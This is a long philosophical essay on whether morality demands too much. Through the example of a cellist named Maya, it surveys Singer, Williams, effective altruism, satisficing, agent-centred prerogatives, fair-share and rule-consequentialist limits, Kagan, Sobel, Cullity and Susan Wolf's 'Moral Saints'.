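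Repetition also makes Singer's moderate principle more demanding. Suppose a loss becomes morally significant at five units. If Maya gives $1,000 at a time, she may stop after the fourth gift. If she gives $10 at a time, she loses less than half a unit even when she gives the last $10 of her $40,000, so no gift is ever a significant loss. She can't easily reply that $10 is too little to prevent anything very bad, since GiveWell estimates that protecting a child with seasonal malaria medicine costs about $7. What she owes can hardly depend on how she divides her giving, so a defender of the moderate principle has to say whether earlier losses count.

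Giving up time raises the same difficulty in a worse form. Nobody in the audience could tell that Maya had missed one hour's practice. But if she gives up each hour, reasoning that one hour makes no difference, she will eventually stop being a cellist. That loss is greater than the sum of the small losses she counted, because much of the value of an hour's practice depends on the other hours she practices.

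Constraints can also expand through repetition. It seems reasonable that Maya should accept a minimal limit on her freedom to spare someone else a much greater loss of his. This explains why she may not make a deafening noise all night. But Cullity observes that driving a car restricts people who are hypersensitive to exhaust fumes, and that someone who competes for a job may beat a rival who has far fewer alternatives. If Maya yielded in every such case, each concession would be small, but together they would leave her free to do very little.

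Cullity thinks we would be assuming what needs proving if we answered that a noisy neighbour interferes with people, whereas someone who drives to work or goes to an audition is simply getting on with her life. The assumption is that people are entitled to do the second kind of thing and not the first. A morality made up only of constraints therefore leaves Maya free to live her own life only if it includes an account of what she is entitled to do even when it inconveniences others.

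### How obligations fill an idle hour

People who reject Singer's principle may still find that their obligations expand if they accept the two assumptions about obligation that Williams rejected. He summed up one of them as "only an obligation can beat an obligation". It is part of what he called the morality system, in which people are blamed for breaking an obligation unless a more stringent one required them to. Under this system, if Maya breaks her promise to visit a friend in order to further an important cause, she escapes blame only if she had an obligation to help the cause.

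Maya had promised the cause nothing, so this obligation must come from something other than a promise. Under the other assumption, which Williams called the "obligation-out, obligation-in" principle, it comes from a more general obligation. The best candidate in her case is an obligation to assist important causes on especially favourable occasions, a suggestion Williams called "limp". The principle looks more natural in an emergency, where there already seems to be a general duty to help people in danger.

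General obligations outlast the occasions that led Maya to accept them, as the case of the collapsed stranger showed. On a free afternoon she may then think that she could be doing something better with her time, and that if she could, she ought to. She now has an obligation not to waste time on things she has no obligation to do. To override it she needs a duty to herself, and Williams considered such duties fraudulent. He wrote that obligation can in this way "come to dominate life altogether".

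This reasoning does not depend on welfare being all that matters or on Maya having to maximise it. Her general obligations might concern justice, gratitude or the spread of knowledge. She could believe that it is always wrong to lie for a good cause, and her obligations could still take up all her free afternoons.

The weakest step is from "could be better employed" to "ought to be". It resembles a maximising principle, though not specifically one about welfare. A Kantian could accept a general duty to help but deny that it applies at every idle moment, because Kant thought that such duties leave some latitude about when and how much to do. Williams claimed only that the thought can take hold. His argument shows how people who are not utilitarians can reason their way into a life dominated by morality, but it does not show that everyone who believes in general duties is committed to such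 a life.

In *A Shelter from Luck*, Queloz draws on Williams's account of what people need to rely on to explain why obligation spreads so readily. An idea that protects such urgent interests has to be insistent. Queloz compares obligation to the high-priority mark on an email, which is useful when only a few messages carry it. If Maya gave everything worth doing that priority, she could no longer treat anything as optional. Queloz also compares obligation that people extend too far to a Roman dictator who keeps his emergency powers after the emergency has ended.

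Williams's main example of the tendency to turn everything into an obligation was Ross, who was not a utilitarian. People of good character want to return kindnesses, and Ross made this a duty of gratitude. He also recognised a duty of justice to upset or prevent any distribution of happiness that fails to match people's merits. Williams called this an incitement to insurrection against the capitalist economy, or any other. Taken literally, the duty would give Maya a reason to act as long as anyone anywhere was happier than they deserved.

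Ross's duty of beneficence has an effect similar to Williams's mechanism, but it is general and maximising from the start, so nobody needs to derive it from a particular obligation. Ross also listed a duty to improve oneself in virtue or intelligence. Maya might defend some of her cello practice on that ground, but she would then be playing out of duty.

Ross's duty is in one respect broader than Singer's principle, which requires people to prevent what is bad. Singer acknowledged that his argument would not apply in a world without preventable evils of this kind. If every famine and epidemic ended, Singer's principle could leave Maya free to play her cello, but Ross's duty would still require her to ask whether she could make someone a little happier or wiser instead.

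### The claim on talents and careers

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English radical William Godwin had already argued that justice requires people to do everything in their power for the general good. He said that he held his own person, like his property, as "a trust in behalf of mankind", and that he was bound to use his talents, strength and time accordingly. He therefore denied that people have a right to do as they like with their lives.

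In Godwin's most notorious example, a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid from a fire. Godwin would save Fénelon, whose writing would benefit thousands, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. By this reasoning, talented people have a stronger claim to rescue, but they also owe more, since a gifted person who spends her life on something less useful withholds a greater benefit.

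Singer's argument leads in the same direction. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine Affluence and Morality* applies it to unnecessary purchases, then says that similar arguments could apply to a person's choice of career. Suppose Maya could retrain as a corporate lawyer and give away an extra $100,000 a year. By GiveWell's estimates, this would save roughly 18 to 28 lives a year. Audiences would lose little if she left the orchestra, because another fine cellist would take her chair. Most other lawyers in her new job, however, would not give the money away.

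This reasoning became influential through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality" inspired Toby Ord and William MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, and more than 11,000 people have since taken its pledge to give away a tenth of their income. The pledge limits what donors commit to give and does not restrict their choice of work. Another organisation in the movement, 80,000 Hours, is named after the number of hours in a typical career and advises people on how to use them.

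The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman brought the claim on careers to a wider public in *Moral Ambition* (English edition 2025). Bregman argues that too many gifted people spend their working lives in well-paid jobs that contribute little, and urges them to take on the world's most serious problems. One of his models is Thomas Clarkson, who gave up a future in the Church to campaign against the slave trade. Bregman also co-founded the School for Moral Ambition to help professionals change course.

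Defenders of the claim on careers have a good argument that morality concerns more than spare money. Work takes up more of most people's lives than anything else they choose, and jobs differ enormously in how much good they do. It would be odd to think hard about a $50 donation and never consider the effects of 80,000 hours of work. They can add that useful work is often absorbing, so a person who changes career may gain more than she loses. Bregman's appeal to ambition relies on this, and someone can accept it without believing that people who stay in their jobs do wrong.

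But "wasting" suggests that talent has a proper use which its owner is neglecting. If Maya came to see her music this way, morality could dominate her life as an ideal even though she recognised no duty to give up the cello. Clarkson is also weak evidence of what she could expect to achieve, because people remember him for a campaign that succeeded.

Recent critics dispute the estimates behind the claim. Larry Temkin, in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), worries that well-funded foreign organisations may draw capable people away from the local institutions that need them. Several contributors to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, argue that effective altruism diverts support from activism whose results are hard to measure. If these critics are right, Maya should be less confident that any particular career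 does the most good. But their criticisms do not show that she may ignore the question, and an activist who accepted them could still believe that she owed her whole working life to the cause.

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to give his earnings away, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2023 was convicted of defrauding its customers. His case shows why a person with a moral mission needs constraints. It is much weaker evidence against earning money in order to give it away, since most people who do so don't commit fraud, and MacAskill had warned against doing harm to bring about good consequences before FTX collapsed.

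The pond case gives little support to a duty to change career. Unlike a donor, who gives up her money a little at a time, Maya would give up her life in music all at once, and on almost any view that is a morally significant loss. The moderate principle would therefore not require her to change career. The strong principle might, if her loss was not comparable to 18 deaths a year.

The claim is harder to resist when the loss is small. Suppose Maya is seventeen, is equally drawn to music and medicine, and would be equally happy in either career. If she would do a little more good in medicine, she can't refuse on the grounds that it would make her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seana Shiffrin and Theron Pummer for the idea that she may still choose music, because people are permitted to determine the main course of their own lives. On this view, a duty that determined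 her career would be objectionable even if it made her no less happy.

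## Rules that limit the duty to help

Many philosophers accept that Maya must help people in need but deny that she must keep helping until she has nothing left worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two general strategies for explaining when she may stop. Philosophers can weaken the duty itself, so that it requires less than the most good she could do, or they can leave the duty as it is and let Maya's own losses count against it.

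Maya's forty gifts illustrate how much the proposals differ. As before, each gift of $1,000 brings other people 100 units of good, and the k-th gift reduces her own good by k units, so a duty to do the most good possible would require all forty.

### Doing enough good

Perhaps Maya only has to do enough good. This view is called satisficing, and the American philosopher Michael Slote defended it in the 1980s. It has some everyday appeal, since someone selling a house may sensibly accept a good price instead of holding out for the best one. Suppose "enough" means two thirds of the most good Maya could do for others. Forty gifts would bring them 4,000 units, and two thirds of that is about 2,667, so she must make 27 gifts. If the total also included her own losses, she would have to make 25.

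Some satisficers add that nobody has a duty to improve a situation in which people already lead reasonably good lives. This rule doesn't reduce Maya's duty to help while children are dying of malaria. If everyone already lived reasonably well, it would free her from having to make comfortable people slightly happier, but Ross's duty of beneficence would still require it.

The two-thirds rule ignores what Maya loses. Under the rule, she may refuse, after her twenty-seventh gift, to press a button that would bring other people another 100 units, even though she would lose nothing by pressing it. Yet if she could save six strangers by giving up her life, she might have to give it up to save four of them. A satisficer could add that she must always do good when she loses nothing by it. But then her losses excuse her from doing more, and it is unclear why the fraction matters.

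Immanuel Kant's account of the duty to help, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), leaves more to Maya's judgment. The duty is "imperfect" and chiefly requires her to make other people's happiness one of her own ends, with latitude about when to act on that end and how much to do. A satisficing rule could require her to do two thirds of the good she could do in every hour, whereas Kant's duty lets her do nothing for anyone on Tuesday afternoon, as long as she does a reasonable amount over time. Latitude therefore reduces the duty's breadth, and breadth is mainly what allows a duty to help to dominate a life.

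Kant also criticised people who find a duty in every choice, calling them "fantastically virtuous". Such a person thinks it matters morally whether he has meat or fish, or beer or wine, when both agree with him. Kant feared that this attitude would turn the government of virtue into a tyranny. His warning would apply to Maya if she worried about whether it was more virtuous to warm up with scales or studies. It applies less clearly to a choice between practising and working at the food bank, because somebody's dinner may depend on her choice.

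Kant's account does not determine how many gifts Maya must make, and Wolf thought Kant could also be read as much more demanding. If latitude means that Maya may do less, she may refuse to help even when helping would require no sacrifice, which was also the problem with satisficing. Robert Noggle and Karen Stohr reply that anyone who refused in such a case would not really have made other people's happiness her end. Their reply is plausible, but it again suggests that Maya is excused only when helping would require a significant sacrifice.

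S. Andrew Schroeder, who finds virtually no consensus on what imperfect duties are, proposes that groups hold them. For example, rich people as a group might have a duty to make sure refugees are fed, while each person has some choice about what she contributes. This would explain how a duty can be binding and still leave Maya latitude, but not how much she must do if the others do nothing.

### Giving one's own losses extra weight

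In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets a person give her own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. If the multiple is ten, Maya may decline a gift when ten times her loss is at least as great as the gain to others. Her ninth gift costs her 9 units, which count as 90, so she must make it. The tenth would cost 10 units, which count as 100, so she may stop. By then she has given $9,000 and lost 45 units.

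Scheffler's reason was that people have both an impersonal point of view, from which Maya's music is one good among billions, and a personal one, from which Maya cares about her music out of all proportion to its impersonal value. He thought an adequate morality should reflect both.

Even if he is right, this does not settle how large the multiple should be. If it were two, Maya would have to make all forty gifts, and if it were a hundred, she could decline even the first. Critics such as Helen Frowe suspect that no single multiple gives acceptable results in every case. Letting the multiple grow with the size of the loss might help. Maya might have to accept a headache if others gained five times what she lost, but not have to give up her legs unless they gained twenty or thirty times as much.

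Scheffler's multiple permits Maya to favour herself but does not require it. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had tried to explain the same freedom by appealing to reasons, arguing that someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise that other people don't share. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), objected that if such a reason outweighs the reasons to help others, it is hard to see how the pianist could be free to help them instead. On this view, Maya would be making a mistake if she made a tenth gift, although most people would admire her for it. A prerogative avoids this problem because she may count her losses ten times over but does not have to.

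### Counting earlier sacrifices

The tenfold prerogative lets Maya stop after nine gifts only because she loses more with each successive gift. Suppose instead that she loses 5 units with every gift. Her loss always counts as 50, which is less than the 100 units others gain, so she must make all forty gifts, and would have to make four hundred if she had the money. Applying the same multiple to the whole series doesn't help, because forty gifts bring others 4,000 units while she loses 200, the same ratio as for a single gift.

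The prerogative protects her time no better than her money. If each hour at the food bank benefits others by 100 units and leaves her 5 units worse off, she must spend every free hour there. The prerogative would protect her from some large single losses, but a duty to help could still govern nearly everything she does.

Some theorists therefore count what Maya has already given up. The simplest way is a lifetime cap on her losses. Suppose the cap is 30 units. If she loses more with each gift, she must make seven, for a total loss of 28 units, because an eighth would bring the total to 36. If she loses 5 units with each gift, she must make six. The cap reflects that all these losses fall within one life. But once she has reached it, she need not spend even $1 to save a drowning child.

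Theron Pummer takes a more flexible approach in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). The more a person has sacrificed or will sacrifice over her life, the more good a further sacrifice must do before she has to make it. Suppose Maya's multiple starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every 5 units she has already lost. If each gift takes 5 units from her, she has lost 50 by the time she considers the eleventh. Her multiple has risen to 20, so the gift counts as a loss of 100, and she may stop. But if she then passes a drowning child and would lose only 1 unit by wading in, that unit counts as 20, and she must save the child.

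The same reasoning can make morality stricter for people who have done little. If Maya had refused for decades to help when she should have, her multiple might fall below ten, and she might have to make a sacrifice that a more generous person could decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who feel a need to "give back" when they retire may be responding to this stricter demand. The multiple should presumably have limits in both directions. However selfish Maya has been, she should not have to die to save two strangers.

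Permissions of this kind need not make morality easy. Pummer argues that people may pursue their own plans only because the sacrifice involved in helping and the importance of autonomy give them permission. He also concludes that many of us must help at least as much over our lives as we would if we were effective altruists. Muñoz notes in a review of the book that Pummer combines pervasive, demanding requirements with extensive freedoms. Pummer relies heavily on intuitions about invented cases, and Violetta Igneski warns in another review that his explanations are of limited value to readers who don't share those intuitions.

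### Fair shares and ideal rules

Liam Murphy thinks Maya could complain about the reason for her sacrifice rather than its size. If she must give more because other people give less, she has to make up for their wrongdoing. In *The Demands of Beneficence* (1993), he proposed that a principle of beneficence should not demand more of people as they expect less compliance from others. On his view, Maya must do what is best, but only up to the sacrifice she would have to make if everyone did their part. If her share would then be $2,000, she must make two gifts, a sacrifice of 3 units. Singer would have her keep giving for as long as other people failed to give.

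In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argued that utilitarianism's real fault is unfairness, and that people who call it too demanding are doing little more than defending the status quo. If the world's needs were so great that every rich person's fair share was $30,000, Maya would still have to make thirty gifts. A fair share limits how much other people's failures to give can add to her duty, but it leaves her free to live her own life only if the shared task is small enough.

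Suppose Maya and another bystander could save a child for $20, but the other bystander refuses to contribute his $10. If Maya owes only her fair share of $10, she need not pay the full $20, which is hard to believe. The blog post *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for others' failings either, and that they suffer far more than Maya would. A defender of the fair-share limit could reply that the other bystander wrongs the child, not Maya. That may be true, but the child still needs another $10 to be saved. The defender would do better to treat rescue as a separate duty and apply fair shares only to long-term giving.

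In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker set out a form of rule-consequentialism on which an act is right if it accords with the set of rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority of a society, say 90 per cent, internalised them. Hooker counted the burden of teaching the rules as well as the results of following them. A rule requiring everyone to give away nearly everything might be extremely difficult to teach, and many people would ignore it. He concluded that people should help those in greater need even when their sacrifices add up to a significant loss, but that this duty has a limit.

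On this view, how many gifts Maya must make depends on how people would respond to different rules. Suppose people would make 80 per cent of the required gifts if the rule were nine, but 30 per cent if it were thirty. They would make about seven gifts each under the easier rule and nine under the harder one. Unless the harder rule took too much effort to teach or made people miserable, it would have better consequences, and Maya would have to make thirty gifts.

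The best rules for a society in which nearly everyone accepts them may also be poor rules for a society in which few people do. Hooker's code includes a rule about preventing disasters, which would stop Maya from blindly following other rules when the results would be terrible. But millions of preventable deaths a year look like a disaster, so Hooker still needs to limit how much Maya must sacrifice to prevent one. The limit with the best consequences may not be comfortable for her.

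The rules that yield a definite number produce these results for Maya.

| Rule | Gifts if the k-th costs k | Her total loss | Gifts if each costs 5 | Her total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the most good possible | 40 | 820 | 40 | 200 |
| Do two thirds of the most good possible for others | 27 | 378 | 27 | 135 |
| Count her losses tenfold | 9 | 45 | 40 | 200 |
| Start at tenfold and add one for every 5 units lost | 7 | 28 | 10 | 50 |
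| Stop at a lifetime loss of 30 units | 7 | 28 | 6 | 30 |
| Give a fair share of $2,000 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The order depends on the chosen figures as well as the rules. With a cap of 300 units, for example, Maya would have to make 24 of the increasingly costly gifts.

### Choosing the course of a life

A rule that counts only losses of welfare would not let Maya, the seventeen-year-old choosing between music and medicine, choose music. She would lose no welfare by becoming a doctor, and multiplying her loss by ten still gives zero. She could choose music only if she had a permission like the one Shiffrin and Pummer defend, to determine the main course of one's own life.

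Philosophers have defended this freedom in several ways. Slote argued that it is good for people to have a wide range of morally permissible options, which they lose if they must always do what is best. Woollard argues that Maya's body, time and money would not truly belong to her if she had to surrender them whenever someone else would gain slightly more. Frances Kamm suggests that if people always had to do what best promoted the good, they would matter only as means to it.

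Woollard's argument faces a difficulty that Kagan raised against another defender of permissions, David Heyd. It may be unjust for society to force a person to make a sacrifice even though she has a duty to make it. Similarly, Maya's ownership of her time may show that nobody else is allowed to take it without showing that she is allowed to spend it as she likes, since people also own their money and sometimes have a duty to give it away.

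A permission to choose one's own course also has limits. If Maya would save thousands more lives as a doctor, her freedom to choose music might not outweigh those lives. The permission also does little to protect her $40,000, since she could make many of the gifts without changing careers. It would probably need to be combined with a limit on sacrifice, as it is in Pummer's account. But it directly addresses the complaint that moral demands determine what her life is for, unlike a cap or a prerogative based on sacrifice.

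### Kagan's challenge to permissions

Kagan complained that most moral philosophers accept permissions without defending them. He thought that defenders of ordinary morality must do more than point out that people find a demanding morality counterintuitive. They must explain why Maya may sometimes refuse to do what is best, why she must sometimes do it, and why doing it is admirable when she was permitted to refuse.

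Kagan argued that Heyd's defence fails this test in two ways. Heyd held that reasons to promote welfare and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength, which would explain why Maya may act on either. But if they can never be compared, nothing explains why she must save a life when she would sacrifice almost nothing by doing so. Heyd also described morality as a means of securing the minimal conditions of cooperation and justice. Kagan replied that society would survive even if nobody ever rescued a stranger, so Heyd's view would allow Maya to walk past the pond.

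In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argued that a successful defence of permissions must appeal to what people sacrifice by acting morally, and he rejected the versions of that appeal he considered. His challenge depends on placing the burden of proof on his opponents, since he starts from a reason to promote the good and asks them to justify departing from it. But many people are at least as confident that Maya may sometimes play the cello as they are that she needs a special justification to do so. Scheffler's appeal to the personal point of view at least offers an explanation of the permission, though a critic may ask whether it merely restates the permission in grander terms.

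Kagan raised a more damaging objection to Scheffler's original theory, which included a prerogative but no constraints against harming people. If Maya may count her losses tenfold, she may let a stranger lose 90 units to avoid losing 10 herself. If causing harm is no worse than allowing it, she may also inflict a 90-unit loss on him to gain 10. By the same reasoning, she may kill two people to save her own life, which even standard consequentialism forbids. In the revised edition of his book, Scheffler said he had changed the prerogative to avoid this objection.

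A more direct answer is to add constraints. Maya may then favour her music over a stranger's greater good when deciding whether to help him, but she may not injure him for the sake of her music. Ross's theory has constraints but no permissions, and it can leave a person no free time. Kagan's objection shows that permissions can put everyone else at risk if there are no constraints. A morality that leaves people room to live their own lives therefore seems to need both. Kagan would accept neither, and his 1991 summary of the book describes it as a sustained attack on the beliefs that required sacrifice has limits and that some acts are wrong even when they promote the overall good.

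### Whose losses count?

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), David Sobel questions whether the complaint that morality demands too much can justify any of these rules. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Joe would live a decent but diminished life with one kidney. Consequentialism requires him to give her the other, and many people think this demands too much of him. But a morality that permits him to refuse also permits Sally's death, and she would lose more by dying than he would by giving up a kidney.

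Sobel argues that people call the first morality too demanding, and not the second, because they already give more importance to losses that a morality requires than to losses that it allows. The objection depends on this distinction, which already rejects consequentialism, so the size of Joe's loss cannot be the fundamental reason to reject it. The same applies to satisficing and Scheffler's prerogative, which reduce the sacrifices of people who could help by permitting greater losses for people who need help.

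Sobel also considers the complaint that consequentialism gives people no break from its demands, and that it might be more acceptable if it allowed an occasional "Morality Reduced Weekend". He replies that people who get no help usually suffer at weekends too. Illness may take over Sally's life as completely as a duty to help could take over Joe's. If the complaint applies to duties that take over a life but not to diseases that do, its defenders still have to explain why that difference matters.

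The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly answers this. It argues that claims about demandingness concern the person who has the duty, so only her losses are relevant. These claims also do not always depend on the distinction between causing and allowing harm. For example, a ban on killing can be very demanding on Maya when it requires her to allow her own death. But this answer mainly establishes what "demanding" covers, and does not show that Joe's kidney should matter more than Sally's life.

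Attila Tanyi points out in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* (2015) that neither Murphy nor Sobel thinks the size of the demands is the real problem. For Murphy the problem is unfairness, and for Sobel it would have to be the difference between required and permitted losses. Sobel maintains his position in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, where he argues that critics of consequentialism must explain which costs count as especially demanding.

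Sobel seems right that the size of Maya's loss cannot by itself show that she may keep the cello. But someone who objects to morality dominating a person's life need not rely on the size of that loss. They might argue, with Williams, that each person has a life to lead, or, with Shiffrin, that people may determine the main course of their own lives. These claims need their own defence, but Sobel does not rule one out.

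### What ordinary duties of help presuppose

Cullity tries to derive a limit on the duty to help from the duty itself. Suppose Maya leaves her cello on a train, and a passenger could hand it in with almost no trouble. Most people would think it wrong of him not to bother. Cullity's argument starts from similar examples, such as passing on information that would reunite someone with a dear friend or help with a lifelong project.

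1. People's interests in friendship, achievement and enjoyment can make it wrong not to help them when helping is easy.
2. A person's interest in having something cannot make it wrong not to help her get it if it is wrong for her to have it.
3. So it must be permissible for people to pursue friendship, achievement and enjoyment.
4. If it is permissible for them, it is permissible for the person who has to help them.
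5. So the duty to help cannot require her to give up these things altogether.

Cullity supports the second step with the example of someone who is cold and would benefit from a coat that belongs to somebody else. She has an interest in the coat, but if it would be wrong for her to take it, that interest is not an acceptable reason for her to do so, and it cannot be an acceptable reason for anyone else to take it for her. He also applies the argument to saving lives, because people have an interest in staying alive largely for the good things their lives can contain.

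Cullity concludes that Maya should count her sacrifices together. She may refuse to give more when the total loss would be so substantial that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it. This test does not set an exact limit, but it would probably protect her music if losing it altogether would be that substantial a loss. He uses the same form of argument to limit how far constraints extend. People must respect one another's freedom to travel and compete for jobs because using that freedom is important and normally permissible, so Maya cannot be required to stay at home to keep out of everyone's way.

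Richard Arneson objected that an earlier version of the argument confuses what is right with what is good. If Maya spends $1,000 on her own pleasure, that pleasure is good for her even if she was wrong to buy it. The same is true of the people who would receive the money, and because they are much poorer, they would gain more from it than she would. So she does more good by giving it to them, even if they then spend it on things they ought to have given up for someone else.

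The disagreement is about the second step. Arneson can say that wrongly obtained comfort still counts in favour of helping someone obtain it, whereas Cullity thinks it gives no reason to help because it is wrongly obtained. The coat example supports Cullity, but a consequentialist could say that taking the coat is wrong only because its owner would lose more than the other person would gain.

The fourth step is also questionable. A child whom Maya's gift saves from malaria can seldom save anyone else, so the child's pleasures need not be wrong even if Maya's are. Cullity's argument is therefore more convincing when it starts from duties to help people as well off as Maya. A defender of the extreme demand could avoid this argument by denying those duties and accepting that the passenger may leave the cello on the train. Cullity acknowledges that he has not shown that our ordinary judgments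 about helping are correct. He claims that nobody can start from all of them and conclude that Maya must give up nearly everything. Singer could keep the judgment about the drowning child, but he might have to abandon many other duties of help that seem just as obvious.

### When morality requires less but still recommends more

Suppose one of these rules is correct and Maya is permitted to stop after nine gifts. Making the tenth might still be better. Scheffler's prerogative removes the requirement to do what is best, but it does not change which act is best from an impersonal point of view. If she believes she should live as morally good a life as she can, she might make all forty gifts and spend her free afternoons at the food bank while knowing that she is permitted to refuse.

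Spencer Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness* (2016), argues that lowering a morality's requirements may not make it less demanding. On his view, a moral theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. He draws an analogy with a burdensome law that nobody enforces or takes seriously, which demands a great deal in one sense but would be odd to worry about.

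Case applies this to satisficing and to the scalar consequentialism of Alastair Norcross, which has no requirements and only ranks acts as better or worse. On Norcross's view, Maya never does wrong by practising. But he also thinks the badness of an act gives people as much reason to avoid it as its wrongness would. If that gives Maya a decisive reason not to murder for profit, Case argues, she may have an equally decisive reason to give away all her disposable income.

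Requirements might still matter because people can blame Maya for breaking them. Case argues that this makes scalar consequentialism less demanding only if wrong acts call for blame in a way that merely worse acts do not, and if being open to blame is part of what makes a theory demanding. Both assumptions seem reasonable. Mill thought that others should not reproach people for doing less than the best. Freedom from that reproach would make a real difference to Maya's life, but it would not help her if she reproached herself for falling short of her own ideal.

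Douglas Portmore's theory is unusual in counting directly against such a life. He thinks that rationality applies first to whole courses of action, which should strike a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest. On this view, Maya may volunteer today and play the cello tomorrow, or the other way round, but it would be irrational for her to plan to give so continuously that she always lived just above the level of a famine sufferer. Awkwardly for the theory, nearly every charitable act in that life could be rational taken by itself, because she might still have balanced it with an afternoon at the cello later. Many people would also deny that the life is irrational, even if they had no wish to live it.

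## The argument that a morally perfect life is not the best life

If Maya makes all forty gifts although she knows that she may stop at nine, she is living by an ideal rather than a requirement. Whether she has chosen well depends on whether moral perfection is a good aim. *Moral Saints* is the best-known argument that it isn't. Wolf began the paper by admitting she was glad that neither she nor the people closest to her were moral saints.

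### The Loving Saint and the Rational Saint

Wolf's saint makes every action as morally good as possible, and a commitment to improving the welfare of others or of society dominates the saint's life. Wolf described two motives that could produce such a life. The Loving Saint finds in other people's happiness what most of us find in comfort, company and the activities we enjoy. If Maya were a Loving Saint, she would give up the cello gladly. The Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty, so if Maya were a Rational Saint, she would miss the cello.

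Wolf thought the two would behave much alike in public. Both would be patient, even-tempered and hospitable, slow to think badly of anyone, and careful not to favour people for qualities they could not help having.

### What a saint has to do without

A saint who spends all her time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has none left to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Wolf did not think a good life must include any one of these, but she thought a life with nothing of the kind would be "strangely barren".

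Some traits would be difficult for a saint even with plenty of time, because they go "against the moral grain". A cynical wit, for example, involves some resignation about people's faults, whereas a saint has reason to look for the best in people and keep trying to improve things. Wolf concluded that a saint could enjoy *Father Knows Best*, a wholesome American family comedy, but perhaps could not laugh at the Marx Brothers in good conscience.

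Gourmet cooking raises a different difficulty, because the labour that goes into a duck pâté in pastry could almost always do more good elsewhere. Wolf thinks people can justify haute cuisine only if they decide not to compare every activity with the most beneficial alternative, a decision a saint would never make. She suspects the same is true of the fine arts, which would include Maya's cello playing.

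Cooking is a more convincing example than wit. A nurse can make bleak jokes about human folly at lunch and treat people harmed by it in the afternoon, and the jokes may help her carry on. But someone who insists that every hour do as much good as possible cannot spend an hour making pastry for its own sake.

Wolf agreed that there is nothing immoral about being an excellent cellist, and that a saint might happen to be one. A good golf game may secure a large donation, and an artist may help society most through her art. If Maya's concerts raised enough money, she could be a saint and practise all day. But her talent would be a "happy accident", and the worth of fine playing could not be her only reason for developing it.

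Wolf accepted that people dislike the thought of saints partly because saints remind them of their own failings, and that this is no argument against being a saint. Her argument depends on the claim that some of the qualities a saint lacks are good, and that we are right to admire them. It is good for people to strive for the excellence of a comedian or a great chef. If striving for this is at least as good as striving for sainthood, then a person who chooses it has not settled for second best. Wolf quoted George Orwell, who wrote in an essay on Gandhi that many people genuinely do not wish to be saints, and doubted that the average human being is a failed saint.

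### Why moral ambition differs from an athlete's

Any consuming aim leaves less room for other things. A swimmer who trains for the Olympics also gives up reading novels, and people often admire her for it. Wolf conceded that if the only trouble with a saint's life were that it was not well rounded, one could fairly reply that being well rounded is no more important than being good.

But she thought that morality dominates a life in a different way. The swimmer may decide that she loves swimming enough to give up much else in life. Her desire to read novels is outweighed by a stronger desire of the same kind. The desire to be as morally good as possible is more like a higher desire, which "subsumes or demotes" the others. If Maya had it, she might come to value her playing only for the money it raised, and the moral aim would have subsumed it. Or she might still long to play but treat the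 longing as a temptation, and so demote it. Either way, she would feel that she had to give up the cello, whereas the swimmer chooses to give up novels.

To Wolf, both kinds of saint seem to lack or deny a self of their own. When the Loving Saint cheerfully cancels a fishing trip because someone needs help, Wolf wonders how much he ever loved fishing, and suspects that he is blind to part of what the world offers. The Rational Saint sees what he is missing, so she suspects him instead of a pathological fear of damnation or an extreme self-hatred.

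Wolf's diagnosis of the Rational Saint is unpersuasive. If Maya skips a concert because children are dying of malaria, their deaths are enough to explain her choice. Wolf's remark about the Loving Saint is more persuasive, though a father may happily sell a guitar he loves to pay for his daughter's operation. We would doubt his love for the guitar only if he gave it up as easily for any stranger who could use the money, which is roughly what a saint would do.

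Wolf noticed that other ideals can take over a person in the same way, such as those of the pure aesthete and the complete egoist. She dismissed them quickly because anyone who fully lived by them would act immorally. She therefore took moral constraints for granted. Her argument is only against letting morality become the purpose of everything else, so it does not imply that Maya may forge a reference for the sake of music.

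### The utilitarian's private ideal

A different moral theory might have a more attractive saint. Utilitarians value talents and pastimes because these make people happy, so they would not want everyone to be a saint. A world with varied ideals would probably be happier, much as Mill argued against Comte. But Wolf pointed out that this does not settle how a utilitarian should live now, when most other people are not saints. He could do far more for the sick and the starving than he would add to his own and his neighbours' happiness by taking up the oboe.

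He might hide his ambition to avoid making other people uncomfortable, but then he would be hypocritical and condescending. He might also allow himself some music because it keeps him fresh for more useful work. Wolf thought this would help a little. But he would have to ration the music and be ready to give it up, and people can feel only rather weak passions under those conditions.

Suppose Maya were such a utilitarian. She would value her playing as part of the general happiness, and not merely as a means to it, because the general happiness includes her own enjoyment. But she would value it only as a part of the general happiness, so she ought to exchange it for anything that produced slightly more. Someone who grows roses because they are beautiful may refuse such an exchange. On Wolf's account, the roses make the gardener happy because she already values their beauty, whereas the utilitarian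 values the roses because they make people happy. Borrowing a phrase from Williams, Wolf said that the utilitarian has "one thought too many".

### Why a limit on duty does not remove the ideal

Kant's theory looks more promising because constraints are central to it. On one reading, a morally perfect person never breaks a limited set of rules, puts some limited effort into helping others and keeping herself in good condition, and is otherwise free to do as she likes. Maya could be perfect in this sense and still spend most evenings playing her cello. Wolf agreed that this was an attraction of the theory, since its perfect followers would keep their own personalities.

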